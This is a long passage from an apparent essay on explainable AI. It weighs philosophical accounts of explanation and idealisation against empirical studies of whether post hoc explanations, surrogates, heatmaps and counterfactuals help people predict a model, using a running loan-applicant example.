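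Páez objects that many different settings of the weights can be equivalent, so even a very large training set may not single out one of them. The same is true of the lender's network. If someone doubles the four numbers in unit B, to 2, −4, 40 and −80, Ana's result becomes −28 and Ben's becomes 2, and every applicant gets the same verdict as before. A person who sees only the verdicts can't tell which version the lender uses, but the lender can open the file and read the weights. The problem therefore limits only what people can infer about the weights from data. Páez's objection does apply to Ana, who has to take the lender's word that the printout is accurate, but that is a problem of secrecy, which an auditor with access to the files could solve.

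The doubled numbers do show that some of the printout's detail makes no difference to the verdicts, which is a different weakness. A well-known objection to Hempel's model uses the example of hexed salt. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so one can validly deduce that a hexed sample will dissolve, but the hex has nothing to do with it. Erasmus and colleagues reply that irrelevant premises may make an explanation much worse but don't stop it from being one. They also deny that the complexity of accurate networks is irrelevant in this way, although some of it evidently is. Anyone who thinks the deduction about hexed salt explains nothing will want explanations to pick out what matters, which a list of all the weights doesn't do.

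Nobody can follow the printout of a large network. Reading 11 million weights at one per second, without a break, would take over four months. A network of the mammogram grader's design performs roughly 1.8 billion multiplications on an image of standard size, which would take a person 57 years at the same rate. Anyone could check a single step, but not keep track of how the steps combine. Páez concludes that the true description is "forever inaccessible to human subjects." This is false if it means that people can't read the description, but true, at least for unaided people, if it means that they can't follow it.

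### Whether something can be an explanation and give nobody understanding

Páez argues that the thesis of Erasmus and colleagues is either trivial or false. He considers it trivial if an "explanation" is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if an explanation is a true account that someone can always give. Erasmus and colleagues say explicitly that they mean accounts that researchers give, so the thesis isn't trivial in this way. It also isn't false for the reason Páez gives, because developers can print an accurate description of the network.

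*ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (Prasetya, 2022) raises a more serious problem, based on another account of explanation. According to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument, as Newton's laws yield the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides. The mammogram grader needs an enormous number of premises and yields only grades of breast tissue. So on Kitcher's account, complexity can count against the explanation itself.

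Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that an unimpressive explanation is still an explanation, though they concede that a network's description may explain only that network's outputs. The reply doesn't fit Kitcher's account well. Kitcher accepts only derivations that belong to the most unifying set, which excludes arguments like the one about hexed salt. On his account, a derivation from a less unifying set isn't an explanation at all. Erasmus and Brunet do agree with Prasetya that people should ask in what sense a network is explainable, instead of whether it is.

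Under the deductive model of explanation, with mathematics in place of laws of nature, something can be an explanation without giving anyone understanding, because the model doesn't mention a reader. Knoks and Raleigh report in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation* that the philosopher Juan Durán defends a similar distinction between the structure of an explanation and the practical matter of giving it to an audience. Philosophers who think an explanation must give its audience understanding will say that the printout isn't an explanation.

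This disagreement is partly about the word "explanation". Erasmus and colleagues think the difficulty with networks has always been understanding the available explanations, and Páez wants the field to call its goal "understandable AI". Both would judge the printout useless to Ana. But the choice of word matters if a law or a contract promises her an explanation. If the word is used in the deductive sense, the lender could keep that promise by sending her 11 million weights and the calculation that leads from her application to the refusal, and she still wouldn't know whether to change jobs.

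## Whether a simplified and partly false explanation can give understanding

The printout of the lender's network is accurate, but Ana can't follow it. A short rule that imitates the network would be easy to follow, but it would probably be wrong about the network's decisions on some applicants. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for software that identifies fake reviews, describes a choice between faithful rationales that nobody can use and friendly stories only weakly connected to what the model did. An explanation can be both accurate and simple, as the lender's original rule was. Accuracy and simplicity conflict when the model is too complicated to read, which is also when people most need an explanation.

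Whether the short rule can help Ana understand the lender's model depends partly on whether understanding is factive, meaning that it requires truth. Knowledge is factive. Nobody can know that the lender ignores debt, because it doesn't. If understanding is factive too, a false account of the model can't make anyone understand it. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski accept this condition because they define understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions correctly. De Regt rejects it. According to Páez, de Regt requires only that a theory be intelligible, be internally consistent and fit the evidence, and a false theory can do all three.

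### The rationalisation objection

A person rationalises a decision by offering a respectable reason that was not the one they acted on. Critics think post hoc explanations are similar. Babic and Cohen (2023), writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, call the algorithms that generate them "insincere-by-design". The objection works best against surrogate models, and runs as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation reaches its outputs by a different calculation from the model's.
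2. Its outputs also sometimes differ from the model's.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives little understanding of the model.
4. So post hoc explanations probably give little understanding of the models they describe.

The first premise is true of surrogates by design. LIME, for example, fits a linear formula to nonlinear networks. Rudin defends a stronger version of the second premise: "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that matched everything the original model computes would equal the original, and people could use it to make the decisions instead. So if people still need the black box, its explanation must be unfaithful somewhere. Rudin adds that a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that people who can't tell whether an explanation is correct can't tell whether to trust it.

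Rudin's argument works for a simple surrogate that gives a verdict on every input, but not for everything the field calls an explanation. Ana's letter contains one true claim about one applicant, so a lender could not use it in place of the model. The printout of the weights is faithful on every input, but it is no simpler than the network. Computational limits are a separate reason to expect simple explanations to be unfaithful. Nick Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), in its revised version, cites proofs that for most non-trivial models, finding an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful takes an impractical amount of computation.

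The word "rationalisation" is also doubtful, because it suggests that the model had a real reason that the explanation hides. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that black-box models don't have the recognisable concerns and beliefs that talk of reasons assumes, and that the outputs of explainable AI are better seen as causal explanations. If so, only the people who give an explanation can be insincere. But the objection doesn't depend on the word, because a causal explanation can still be wrong about the cause.

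### Useful falsehoods in science

The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists often gain understanding from models that misdescribe the things they study. The usual example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, using a constant R:

PV = nRT

The law treats a gas as a collection of molecules that don't interact, although real molecules do. A more accurate equation adds corrections:

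PV = nRT × (1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …)

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. When the gas is thin, n/V is small and the corrections almost vanish. If the bracket is 1.005, the simple law is wrong by half a percent. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that the simple law even has an advantage over the accurate equation, because it highlights that the interactions make practically no difference under these conditions.

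Philosophers call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealisation. Fleisher argues that LIME's surrogates are idealisations too, because they have the same benefits. They are simple, and they mark features as unimportant by leaving them out, much as the gas law sets the interactions to zero. They also highlight one pattern over others. An idealisation can do this by misrepresenting things that matter. For example, biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats feed their hungry neighbours. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution, but including them would make it harder to see how sharing is beneficial in the long run.

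These examples refute the third premise as a general claim. A model can work differently from its target, sometimes give different results, and still help people understand the target. The examples don't show that any particular surrogate succeeds, and Fleisher allows that successful uses may currently be rare.

Someone who thinks understanding is factive can also accept the example of the gas law. The law assumes that molecules never interact, but a physicist who uses it believes that they do interact and that this hardly matters in a thin gas. Both beliefs are true, so a false statement can lead to true beliefs in a reader who knows how to interpret it. Ana doesn't know how to interpret LIME's explanation in this way. If LIME gives job length a weight of zero, she can't tell whether the lender ignores job length or whether LIME sampled only applicants with under two years in their jobs.

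### "True enough"

Catherine Elgin describes acceptable falsehoods as "true enough". Oh and Jin (2026) explain in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that, on this view, whether a representation is acceptable depends on the larger argument, explanation or theory it belongs to. Being true enough is therefore different from being, say, 95% accurate. Sullivan's example is the London Underground map, which straightens the lines and distorts the layout of the tunnels. It is true enough for a passenger changing trains, but not for an engineer who wants to dig beside a tunnel.

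Páez defends surrogates by arguing that a surrogate has to resemble the original model in the functions that interest the user, but doesn't have to be true of it. Someone using a small decision tree as a surrogate can see which features matter and how they combine, and can answer what-if questions by following other branches. Páez holds that using a surrogate correctly is evidence of understanding the original. Researchers can measure an explanation's usefulness, for instance by varying how faithful it is and testing how well people then predict the model's behavior.

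However, the case Páez describes in most detail doesn't support this defence. It is a short list of if-then rules for estimating stroke risk, which performed about as well as some more complex methods. Benjamin Letham, Rudin and colleagues trained the list on the same data as the complex models, to make its own predictions, so it doesn't imitate any of them. It is the kind of readable model Rudin wants people to use instead of a black box. Páez's other examples include decision trees for diabetes risk that do imitate a more complex model.

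Others defend surrogates for narrower purposes. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations that don't replicate a system's reasoning can still improve clinicians' functional understanding, which is roughly an understanding of what the system does but not how. It argues that such explanations can also make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* argues that people who want to judge whether a decision was justified often need only an explanation in the everyday terms of beliefs and goals, provided that it tracks the system's behaviour. For example, people can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win.

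A surrogate like Rudin's, which predicted rearrest from race, can track a model's behaviour fairly well and still mislead a judge about which facts the model uses.

### When a falsehood is harmless

Sullivan compares the gas law with a less successful idealisation. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the simplification was later dropped. Like the gas law, the simplification made a calculation easier by assuming something false, but the false assumption affected the answer people wanted from the model.

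The comparison suggests three conditions under which a false simplification is harmless:

- *The reader knows about it.* Sullivan attributes the success of the gas law mainly to its audience, who generally know enough physics to see where the idealisations lie. Most people who receive explanations of AI systems don't have this advantage.
- *It has known bounds.* Physicists know that the law fails at high pressure, and they have other equations for those cases.
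- *It makes no difference to the question asked.* Molecular attraction hardly affects the pressure of a thin gas, but the distance that road pollution travels has a large effect on how much of it comes from roads.

The third condition matters most. If a simplification doesn't affect the answer to the reader's question, the reader gets the right answer even without knowing that anything was simplified. The other two conditions protect readers who go on to ask a different question.

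Researchers who study a network can find where a simplified explanation fails more easily than physicists can, because they can run the network and the surrogate on as many inputs as they like and record where the two disagree. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) would require a surrogate to reproduce the black box on every observation available so far, though this carries no guarantee about future ones. This rule would exclude the ideal gas law as a theory of all gases, because measurements at high pressure conflict with it, but would allow it as a theory of thin gases.

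### A surrogate that leaves out job length

Suppose that the lender's network gives the same verdicts as the old rule, and that someone builds a surrogate for it that ignores time in the job:

approve if income − 2 × debt is 20 or more

Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants have at least two years in their jobs. The surrogate is right about all 800, and about the 50 newer employees who score below 20 and the 50 who score 40 or more. It is wrong about the other 100 newer employees, who score at least 20 but less than 40. It gives "approve" for all of them, but the lender refused every one. Ana, who scores 26, is one of these 100.

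The surrogate therefore agrees with the network 90% of the time, as in Rudin's example, but all its errors are about people the lender refused, who are the most likely to want an explanation. If 200 of the longer-serving applicants scored below 20, the lender refused 350 people in total, and the surrogate is wrong about 100 of them, or 29%. It is wrong about two thirds of the 150 newer employees the lender refused.

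Whether this matters to a particular person depends on the question they ask.

| Question | Does leaving out job length matter? |
|---|---|
| Ben, who is staying in his job: "Would I still qualify with 1 thousand more debt?" | No. His score would fall from 21 to 19, and both the surrogate and the lender would refuse him. |
| Ben: "Would I still qualify if I changed jobs on the same pay?" | Yes. The surrogate would approve him, but the lender would refuse him. |
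| Ana: "How much extra income makes up for 1 thousand of debt?" | No. The answer is 2 thousand in both. |
| Ana: "Why did the lender refuse me?" | Yes. The surrogate approves her, so it can't explain a refusal. |
| An auditor: "Does the lender treat new employees differently?" | Yes. The surrogate treats them the same as everyone else. |

The surrogate correctly represents how income and debt trade off for every applicant, including those whose verdicts it gets wrong. Someone could defend it as an idealisation that highlights this pattern, as the model of the bats highlights the benefits of sharing. This defence works for Ana's question about debt, but not for her question about the refusal.

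Sullivan proposes tests for idealisations of this kind, based on Michael Strevens's view that an idealisation should distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. One test requires the explanation to match the model's output on every input, which the surrogate fails. A looser version requires only a high enough probability of a match. The surrogate would pass with a threshold of 80%, though Sullivan suspects that may be too low. Another test removes the facts that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model's decision stays the same.

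The network can't run without a number for years in the job, so the result of this last test depends on which number the tester puts in. If the tester puts in the average of four years, the network approves Ana, so her job length made a difference and the surrogate fails in her case. It passes in Ben's case, because the network approves him with four years as well as with three. But if the tester puts in one year, the network refuses Ben, and the surrogate fails in his case too. Anyone using the test therefore has to decide which alternative values count.

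Sullivan concludes that LIME, counterfactual explanations and SHAP often fail as idealisations. SHAP is a widely used feature attribution method based on game theory. In one comparison of such methods, the best approached only 85% agreement with the black box. Other researchers built models for which LIME and SHAP hid the most important feature. The evidence is weaker for the test that removes features, because Sullivan knows of no experiment that has carried it out.

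The lender's surrogate becomes true if we state which applicants it covers: "For applicants with two years or more in their job, approve at 20." A second surrogate, "approve at 40", is true of everyone else, and together they make up the lender's whole rule. Sullivan similarly suggests using several imperfect explanations together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. But somebody has to decide how to weigh explanations that conflict, and giving people several at once can confuse them.

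Sullivan also separates explaining a decision from advising someone how to change it. Advice may leave out the main reason for a refusal if the applicant can't do anything about it, as long as nobody presents the advice as an explanation. But advice must account for connections in the world that the model leaves out. An accurate explanation of the lender's rule can treat income and job length as separate inputs, but advice to Ana must consider them together, because moving to a better-paid job would change both.

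*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that post hoc explanations can't help people contest decisions, because they have no formal relationship to the process that produced the output. This is too sweeping. Ana's counterfactual letter states what the lender's model would do if her income were different. If the lender had refused someone with an income of 64 who was otherwise identical to her, she could use the letter to show that something was wrong. The objection does apply to the surrogate without job length, which would not show Ana the two-year rule if she wanted to challenge it.

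### Explanations of models used in science

Scientists often explain a model because they want to learn about the thing it predicts. Oh defends this practice with "bounded factivity", which means truth within limits and simplifications that the user openly acknowledges. On this view, a post hoc explanation suggests hypotheses, for example about a disease, which researchers then test against other evidence. Boge and Mosig (2025) similarly argue in *Put it to the Test* that the outputs of explainable AI can give genuine scientific understanding if researchers make them testable and use them as part of a research process.

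Oh also compares AI models with human experts, who often make good decisions and reconstruct their reasons afterwards. People trust these experts because of their record, so Oh suggests that people might accept post hoc explanations of AI in the same way. But an expert's record of good decisions doesn't show that the expert explains them accurately, so the explanations need their own record. Oh partly accepts this by defending only methods that do better than random attribution, which many popular methods don't, according to work that Oh cites.

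Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model doesn't establish how the world works. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match outcomes in the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither shows whether the model reaches its answers in the same way the world produces the outcomes.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the image. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.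 The explanations were faithful, but people had to know where the images came from to see that the markers had nothing to do with the disease.

Testing at new hospitals exposed that fault, but it can't expose every fault of this kind. Oh and Jin imagine a network that responds to how patients are positioned, in a world where sick and healthy patients are positioned differently at every hospital. The network would pass every test on ordinary data, and a faithful explanation would show that it relies on position, but not whether position has anything to do with the illness. To find out, researchers would need an image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. They would have to make one, for example by editing the signs of disease into a healthy patient's X-ray, which would require already knowing something about what the disease looks like.

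## Testing whether explanations help people predict a model

Ana's letter led her to expect that the lender would refuse Ben. Asking her to predict his result is a small version of a test called forward simulation, in which people see an input, predict the model's output, and score a point for each correct prediction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) distinguishes this from counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input with its output and explanation, and then predict what the model would do if someone changed that input. For example, Ana could be asked whether one more year in her job would have got her the loan.

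### How the test works

A researcher who wanted to test the lender's letters by forward simulation could proceed as follows:

1. *Learning.* Participants look through some past applications and the lender's verdicts. Half of the participants also read the letters.
2. *Testing.* Participants look at new applications without the verdicts and write down what they think the lender decided.
3. *Scoring.* The researcher counts the answers that match the lender's verdicts. It doesn't matter whether the applicants later repaid.
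4. *Comparison.* The researcher compares the scores of the people who read letters with the scores of those who didn't.

Showing explanations during testing can spoil the result if they reveal the model's output. Ana's letter reveals that the lender refused her, so participants who read it during testing could copy the answer from it. For this reason, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) withhold all explanations during testing in *ConSim*. Other researchers show explanations during testing but choose a kind that doesn't reveal the output.

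Forward simulation is attractive because it has people predict the model instead of asking them how well they feel they understand it. It also works for any kind of explanation, since the same questions can follow a letter, a chart or a list of weights. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, treat successful prediction as evidence of understanding, though not the whole of it. They also regard it as a minimum requirement, because an explanation that can't help people predict a model in a simple, controlled setting is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice.

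A person can score well and still have a large gap in their understanding. Someone who believed the surrogate rule "approve at 20", which ignores job length, would get about 18 out of 20 randomly chosen applicants right and might never discover that new employees face a higher bar. Even someone who answered "approved" every time would get about 13 right, because the lender approved 650 of the 1,000 applicants. If the researcher drew half the test cases from new employees, the person who believed "approve at 20" would get only about 15 right. But choosing test cases this way requires knowing what people are likely to miss, and with a real black box the researcher may not know that.

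People can also predict a model without having learned anything about it. If a network rarely makes mistakes sorting photographs of cats and dogs, anyone who can tell the two animals apart can predict its output. Even a perfect score shows only that a person can predict the model's behaviour, not that they understand how it works or how it was trained.

### Understanding the task, the model and the model's errors

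In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) examined 32 papers that measured people's understanding quantitatively. They concluded that every measure of behaviour concerned one of three things, which they define as functions of the input.

| What a person might understand | Definition | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The true answer for each input | Would this applicant repay? |
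| The model | The model's output for each input | Does the lender approve this applicant? |
| The model's errors | Whether the output differs from the true answer | Is the lender wrong about this applicant? |

A person might try to predict three things about a loan applicant: the lender's verdict, whether the applicant would repay, and whether the verdict is right. When there are only two possible answers to each, knowing any two gives the third. If the lender refused Ana and she would have repaid, the verdict was wrong. But an explanation can improve a person's understanding of one without improving the others. For example, Ana might learn to predict every verdict and still not know who would repay.

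Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, measures how well they understand the model. Many experiments instead show people the model's prediction and ask for the true answer, which measures how well they understand the task. These measures are easy to confuse because researchers may describe either result as better understanding of the AI.

Chen and colleagues prove that explanations have a limit here. If people can't see the model's prediction for a case, an explanation derived from the model can help them work it out. If they can see the prediction, the explanation can't improve their judgement of the true answer, or of whether the model is wrong, unless they bring some relevant knowledge of their own. The argument runs as follows:

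1. Existing methods derive explanations from the model alone.
2. So, for a given input, the explanation contains no information about the true answer beyond what the model already has.
3. The model's prediction is the best it can make with that information.
4. So a person who knows nothing about the task can't do better than accept the prediction, whether or not they see an explanation.

Their example is an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort articles by topic with a model's help. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of characters with sport. But the alien can't tell whether "basketball" has anything to do with sport, so it can't use the explanation to recognize when the model has made a mistake.

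A loan officer has useful background knowledge that the alien lacks. Suppose an explanation shows that the lender refused a nurse because she was new to her job, but the officer knows that she had moved to a better ward after ten years at the same hospital. The officer could reasonably suspect that the model was wrong about her. Chen and colleagues call this knowledge "intuition" and describe two ways it can help. People may know that a feature is irrelevant, as the researchers did with the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, or that the model uses a relevant feature in the wrong direction.

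The argument depends heavily on its third step, which assumes that no model makes a poor prediction while its explanation contains the information needed for a better one. The result also applies only to a single case in which people can see the prediction. Someone might still study explanations of a good model for a week and then do better on new cases without the model's help.

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explaining a program's rules to people helps them play a game. The program learned rules for winning noughts and crosses, and the researchers used these rules to teach people a game with the same structure but a different appearance. People played better with explanations than after practising alone if the rules were short and easy to carry out. More demanding rules, though true, made people play worse than if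 they had received no explanation. The researchers scored people on their own moves and not on predicting the program's, so these results are about learning the task.

Chen and colleagues also tested how people's intuitions affect their response to explanations. They asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, given the person's age and education, an AI's prediction, and an explanation showing which of the two features mattered more. For 106 participants, they replaced the names of the features with "A" and "B", so that these participants could make little use of what they knew about income. This group agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who could see the names.

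Another comparison isolated the effect of the explanation, using the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the AI predicted, for example, a high income for a young person with a master's degree and the explanation pointed to education, these participants agreed with the prediction 91% of the time. When the predictions were the same but the explanation pointed to age, they agreed 84% of the time, so the explanation did affect their answers. But the experiment measured agreement with an artificial AI, not whether people correctly identified its mistakes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test their theorems directly.

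In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. Knowing what a model will do and knowing when to overrule it are different skills, and an experiment that measures only one can't show whether people have the other.

### Varying how correct an explanation is

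Early forward simulation experiments gave mixed results. In 2020 Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. The maps helped people notice some features the network responded to, but did little to help them predict its output on new images. In the same year, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested people before and after they saw explanations, to isolate the explanations' effect. Only some kinds of explanation helped, and combining several kinds gave no significant improvement, as Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*.

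One possible reason is that the explanations were unfaithful. In 2022, Julien Colin and colleagues compared explanation methods on image tasks and found no clear relationship between how correct a method's explanations were and how well people predicted the model. According to Baer and colleagues, however, the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, and people may have relied on their own ability to recognise the images. To find out whether correctness matters, researchers would have to vary only correctness, in a task where prior knowledge doesn't help.

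Baer and colleagues designed such an experiment. Participants saw a wavy line on a chart with unlabeled axes and had to predict whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. Each line was a random walk of 200 points. The researchers had added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) over a 30-point stretch somewhere along it. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily tell which one mattered. A heatmap over the chart highlighted the stretch that had supposedly determined the AI's decision. It didn't show whether the stretch contained a peak or a valley, so participants still had to look at the line and work out the rule.

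The researchers simulated the AI's decisions with the rule about peaks and valleys instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would highlight. They made the heatmap less correct by sliding it sideways. In the four conditions, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the right stretch of the line, and any remainder covered an irrelevant part next to it. The heatmaps looked equally convincing in all four.

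The researchers recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and assigned each to one condition. Participants first made 20 predictions and learned the AI's actual decision after each one. They then made 20 more without feedback, and only these counted toward the test score. Guessing would give an average score of 50%.

| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Average test score | People who could state the rule |
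|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Lowering correctness from 100% to 70% reduced people's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), or about three more mistakes in 20. The standardised effect (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread of scores) was 0.76, which is fairly large. At 55% correctness, the drop was 16.5 points, with an effect of 0.87.

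It is unclear whether scores drop when heatmaps are 85% correct. The average was 6.6 points lower than with fully correct heatmaps, an effect of 0.31, but the interval runs from a drop of 14.8 points (nearly three answers in 20) to a gain of 1.7. Going from 85% to 70% lowered scores by 8.1 points, but a further decrease to 55% made no meaningful difference. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a drop of ten points would matter, and they could rule out one that large between 70% and 55%.

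They interpret this pattern as a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which explanations stop helping. The evidence for a sharp threshold is limited. People in the 70% condition already scored close to chance, so scores had little room to fall further at 55%. The two drops between 100% and 70% were similar in size, at 6.6 and 8.1 points, which would also fit a steady decline to chance. Testing more conditions in that range would help distinguish a threshold from a steady decline.

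The percentages also can't be carried over to other kinds of explanation. The 90% of applicants on whom "Approve at 20" agrees with the lender is a different measure from how much of a heatmap covers the right part of a line. Baer and colleagues also shifted the heatmap in a random direction each time, and they note that systematic errors might affect people differently. An explanation of the lender's model could have such an error if it highlighted the right feature for most applicants but consistently missed it for new employees.

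#### Poor scores with correct explanations

People shown fully correct heatmaps averaged 69%, but they fell into two groups. Of the 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right. Most of the other 28 did much worse, and many scored close to 50%. Making the heatmaps less correct mainly reduced the number of people who did well. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 cases right.

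More than half of a group of graduates scored below 80% even with a perfectly correct explanation of a simple rule and 20 rounds of practice and feedback. Baer and colleagues don't know why. Some people may not have tried very hard, since the study was online and took a median of about 12 minutes. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four conditions described only the heatmap, for example by answering that the AI focused on the "hot" areas. They may not have realised that they were supposed to look at the line underneath. A perfect score may also be impossible, because the random walk sometimes hides the peak or valley.

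This result gives some support to philosophers who think understanding takes more than receiving true information. Everyone in the 100% condition received equally correct explanations, but only some people could use them. The result also counts against the common practice of judging explanation methods by correctness alone. A lender could make its explanations perfectly faithful and still find that most applicants couldn't use them.

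#### Good predictions from the wrong rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 people in the 100% condition who got at least 16 of the 20 cases right, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. The 11 who didn't describe the peaks and valleys are unlikely to have just been lucky, since someone who guesses has only about a 0.6% chance of scoring that high.

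Baer and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have learned to connect certain shapes under the heatmap with certain classes without forming an accurate idea of the AI's rule. Or they may have learned the rule but been unable to put it into words, which is difficult with an abstract squiggle. Researchers can't tell which happened from a single written answer. They would have to interview people afterwards or ask them to think aloud.

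The opposite mismatch also occurred. In the 85% condition, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but only eight of them got 16 or more cases right. Some may have known the rule but had trouble applying it when the heatmap pointed slightly to one side. Others may have mentioned "peaks" without understanding much, since the coders counted brief answers as correct. People can therefore be able to predict a model or explain it without being able to do both, which makes it harder to rank them by how well they understand it.

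Every condition in the experiment included a heatmap, so the near-chance scores at 70% and 55% don't show whether poor heatmaps were useless or distracted people from a pattern they might otherwise have found. The simulated AI was also always right, so learning the model was the same as learning the task, whereas the two can be quite different with a real model.

### Ranges instead of single counterfactuals

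Ana's letter gives one income that would have got her the loan. The lender could instead give her a range for each feature: "With an income of 64 to 70 and a debt of 9 to 12, you would have been approved." This holds for every combination, since even the least favourable, an income of 64 and a debt of 12, scores 64 − 24 = 40. Ranges give her more information about the rule than a single point does, so they might help her predict other cases.

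Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two kinds of counterfactual in a study of 236 people who estimated house prices with an AI's help. They gave each person either no explanation, an importance score for each feature, single counterfactuals, or ranges. The counterfactuals described changes to a house that would lower the AI's valuation by 50,000.

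In the first part, people estimated the true prices of 20 houses after seeing the AI's valuation of each one and, except in the group without explanations, an explanation of it. Those who received ranges made slightly smaller errors than those who received no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The reductions for single counterfactuals (0.12) and importance scores (0.10) were not statistically significant.

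In the second part, people saw 20 more houses without the AI's valuation or an explanation, and had to estimate both the true price and what the AI would predict. The groups didn't differ significantly on either estimate. Ranges had helped people when they could see the AI's valuation, but there was no sign that these people had learned to predict the AI.

In the study by Röber and colleagues, only ranges did significantly better than no explanation. The differences between the three kinds of explanation weren't significant, so the study doesn't establish that ranges are better than single counterfactuals, although Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations. Ranges improved people's estimates of true prices, which in the terms of Chen and colleagues is understanding of the task. The part of the study that measured understanding of the model found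 no benefit, so the results don't support the conclusion that ranges improve "model understanding".

The improvement may not even reflect better understanding of house prices. In the last part of the study, people could either estimate a price themselves or leave it to the AI. When they could see all the information about the house, those who had received ranges chose the AI more often than those without explanations. Participants generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves. If ranges also made people stay closer to the AI's valuations in the first part, their estimates would have improved even if they learned nothing about houses or the AI.

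### Asking questions instead of reading a report

An explanation can also fail by giving people everything at once. Mindlin and colleagues compared a written report with a dialogue in which people chose their own questions. They recruited 200 lay users online and asked them to predict whether a model would classify someone as earning more than $50,000 a year, based on mostly familiar facts such as occupation and age.

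Participants first made predictions about ten people using only intuition. They then worked through ten teaching cases. In each one, they made a prediction, saw the model's output, received explanations, and tried a slightly altered version of the case. Finally, they predicted the model's output for the original ten people without help.

Both groups could see the same explanations, which included the most important features, counterfactuals, and the effect of changing one feature with the others held fixed. One group received all of them in a report organised by topic. The other saw a list of questions, such as which attributes had the biggest impact, and clicked on the ones they wanted answered. The dialogue was quite limited because people couldn't type their own questions.

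The dialogue group predicted the model significantly better than the report group in the final test (p = 0.004), although the dialogue interface added no new information. Mindlin and colleagues don't give an effect size, but their test statistic and group sizes imply a moderate one. A randomly chosen person from the dialogue group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the report group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In the initial test, the figure was about 52%, so the groups started nearly equal.

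The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 participants, 53 in the dialogue group and 54 in the report group. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, finished too quickly or didn't complete the study. They also excluded people who justified their final answers with "work-life balance", a random feature that the explanations always described as unimportant. This last rule was meant to catch inattentive participants, but it could also remove people who were paying attention and misunderstood the model. The result therefore describes attentive users who avoided that mistake, and the comparison would be biased if one format caused the mistake more often.

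People who asked more questions about individual features tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.51. This doesn't show that the questions caused the understanding, because people who were already more curious or capable may have asked more of them. The highest scorers typically began by asking which features mattered most and then explored what happened when one of them changed, which resembles Grimm's idea of working a lever to see what else moves. Both the highest and the lowest scorers rated the explanations about changing one feature as the least useful, even though the highest scorers used them the most.

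*SIMXAI* (2026) reports a larger improvement, but on a different measure. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues replaced the conversational part of an older explanation system with a language model and kept the underlying explanations the same. Thirty lay users tried both versions, and the share of questions they answered correctly rose from 59% to 92%. They could consult the system while answering. The scores therefore measure how easily people could get information out of the system, which matters in practice, but not whether they could predict the model without it.

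### Language models in place of human participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Mindlin and colleagues paid about £1,200 to compare two ways of presenting explanations. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7 by using a language model as the participant. The language model received a description of the task, some examples with the explained model's outputs, and in some settings explanations, then predicted the outputs for new examples. They present this as a way to compare many methods cheaply before running human studies, not as a replacement for them.

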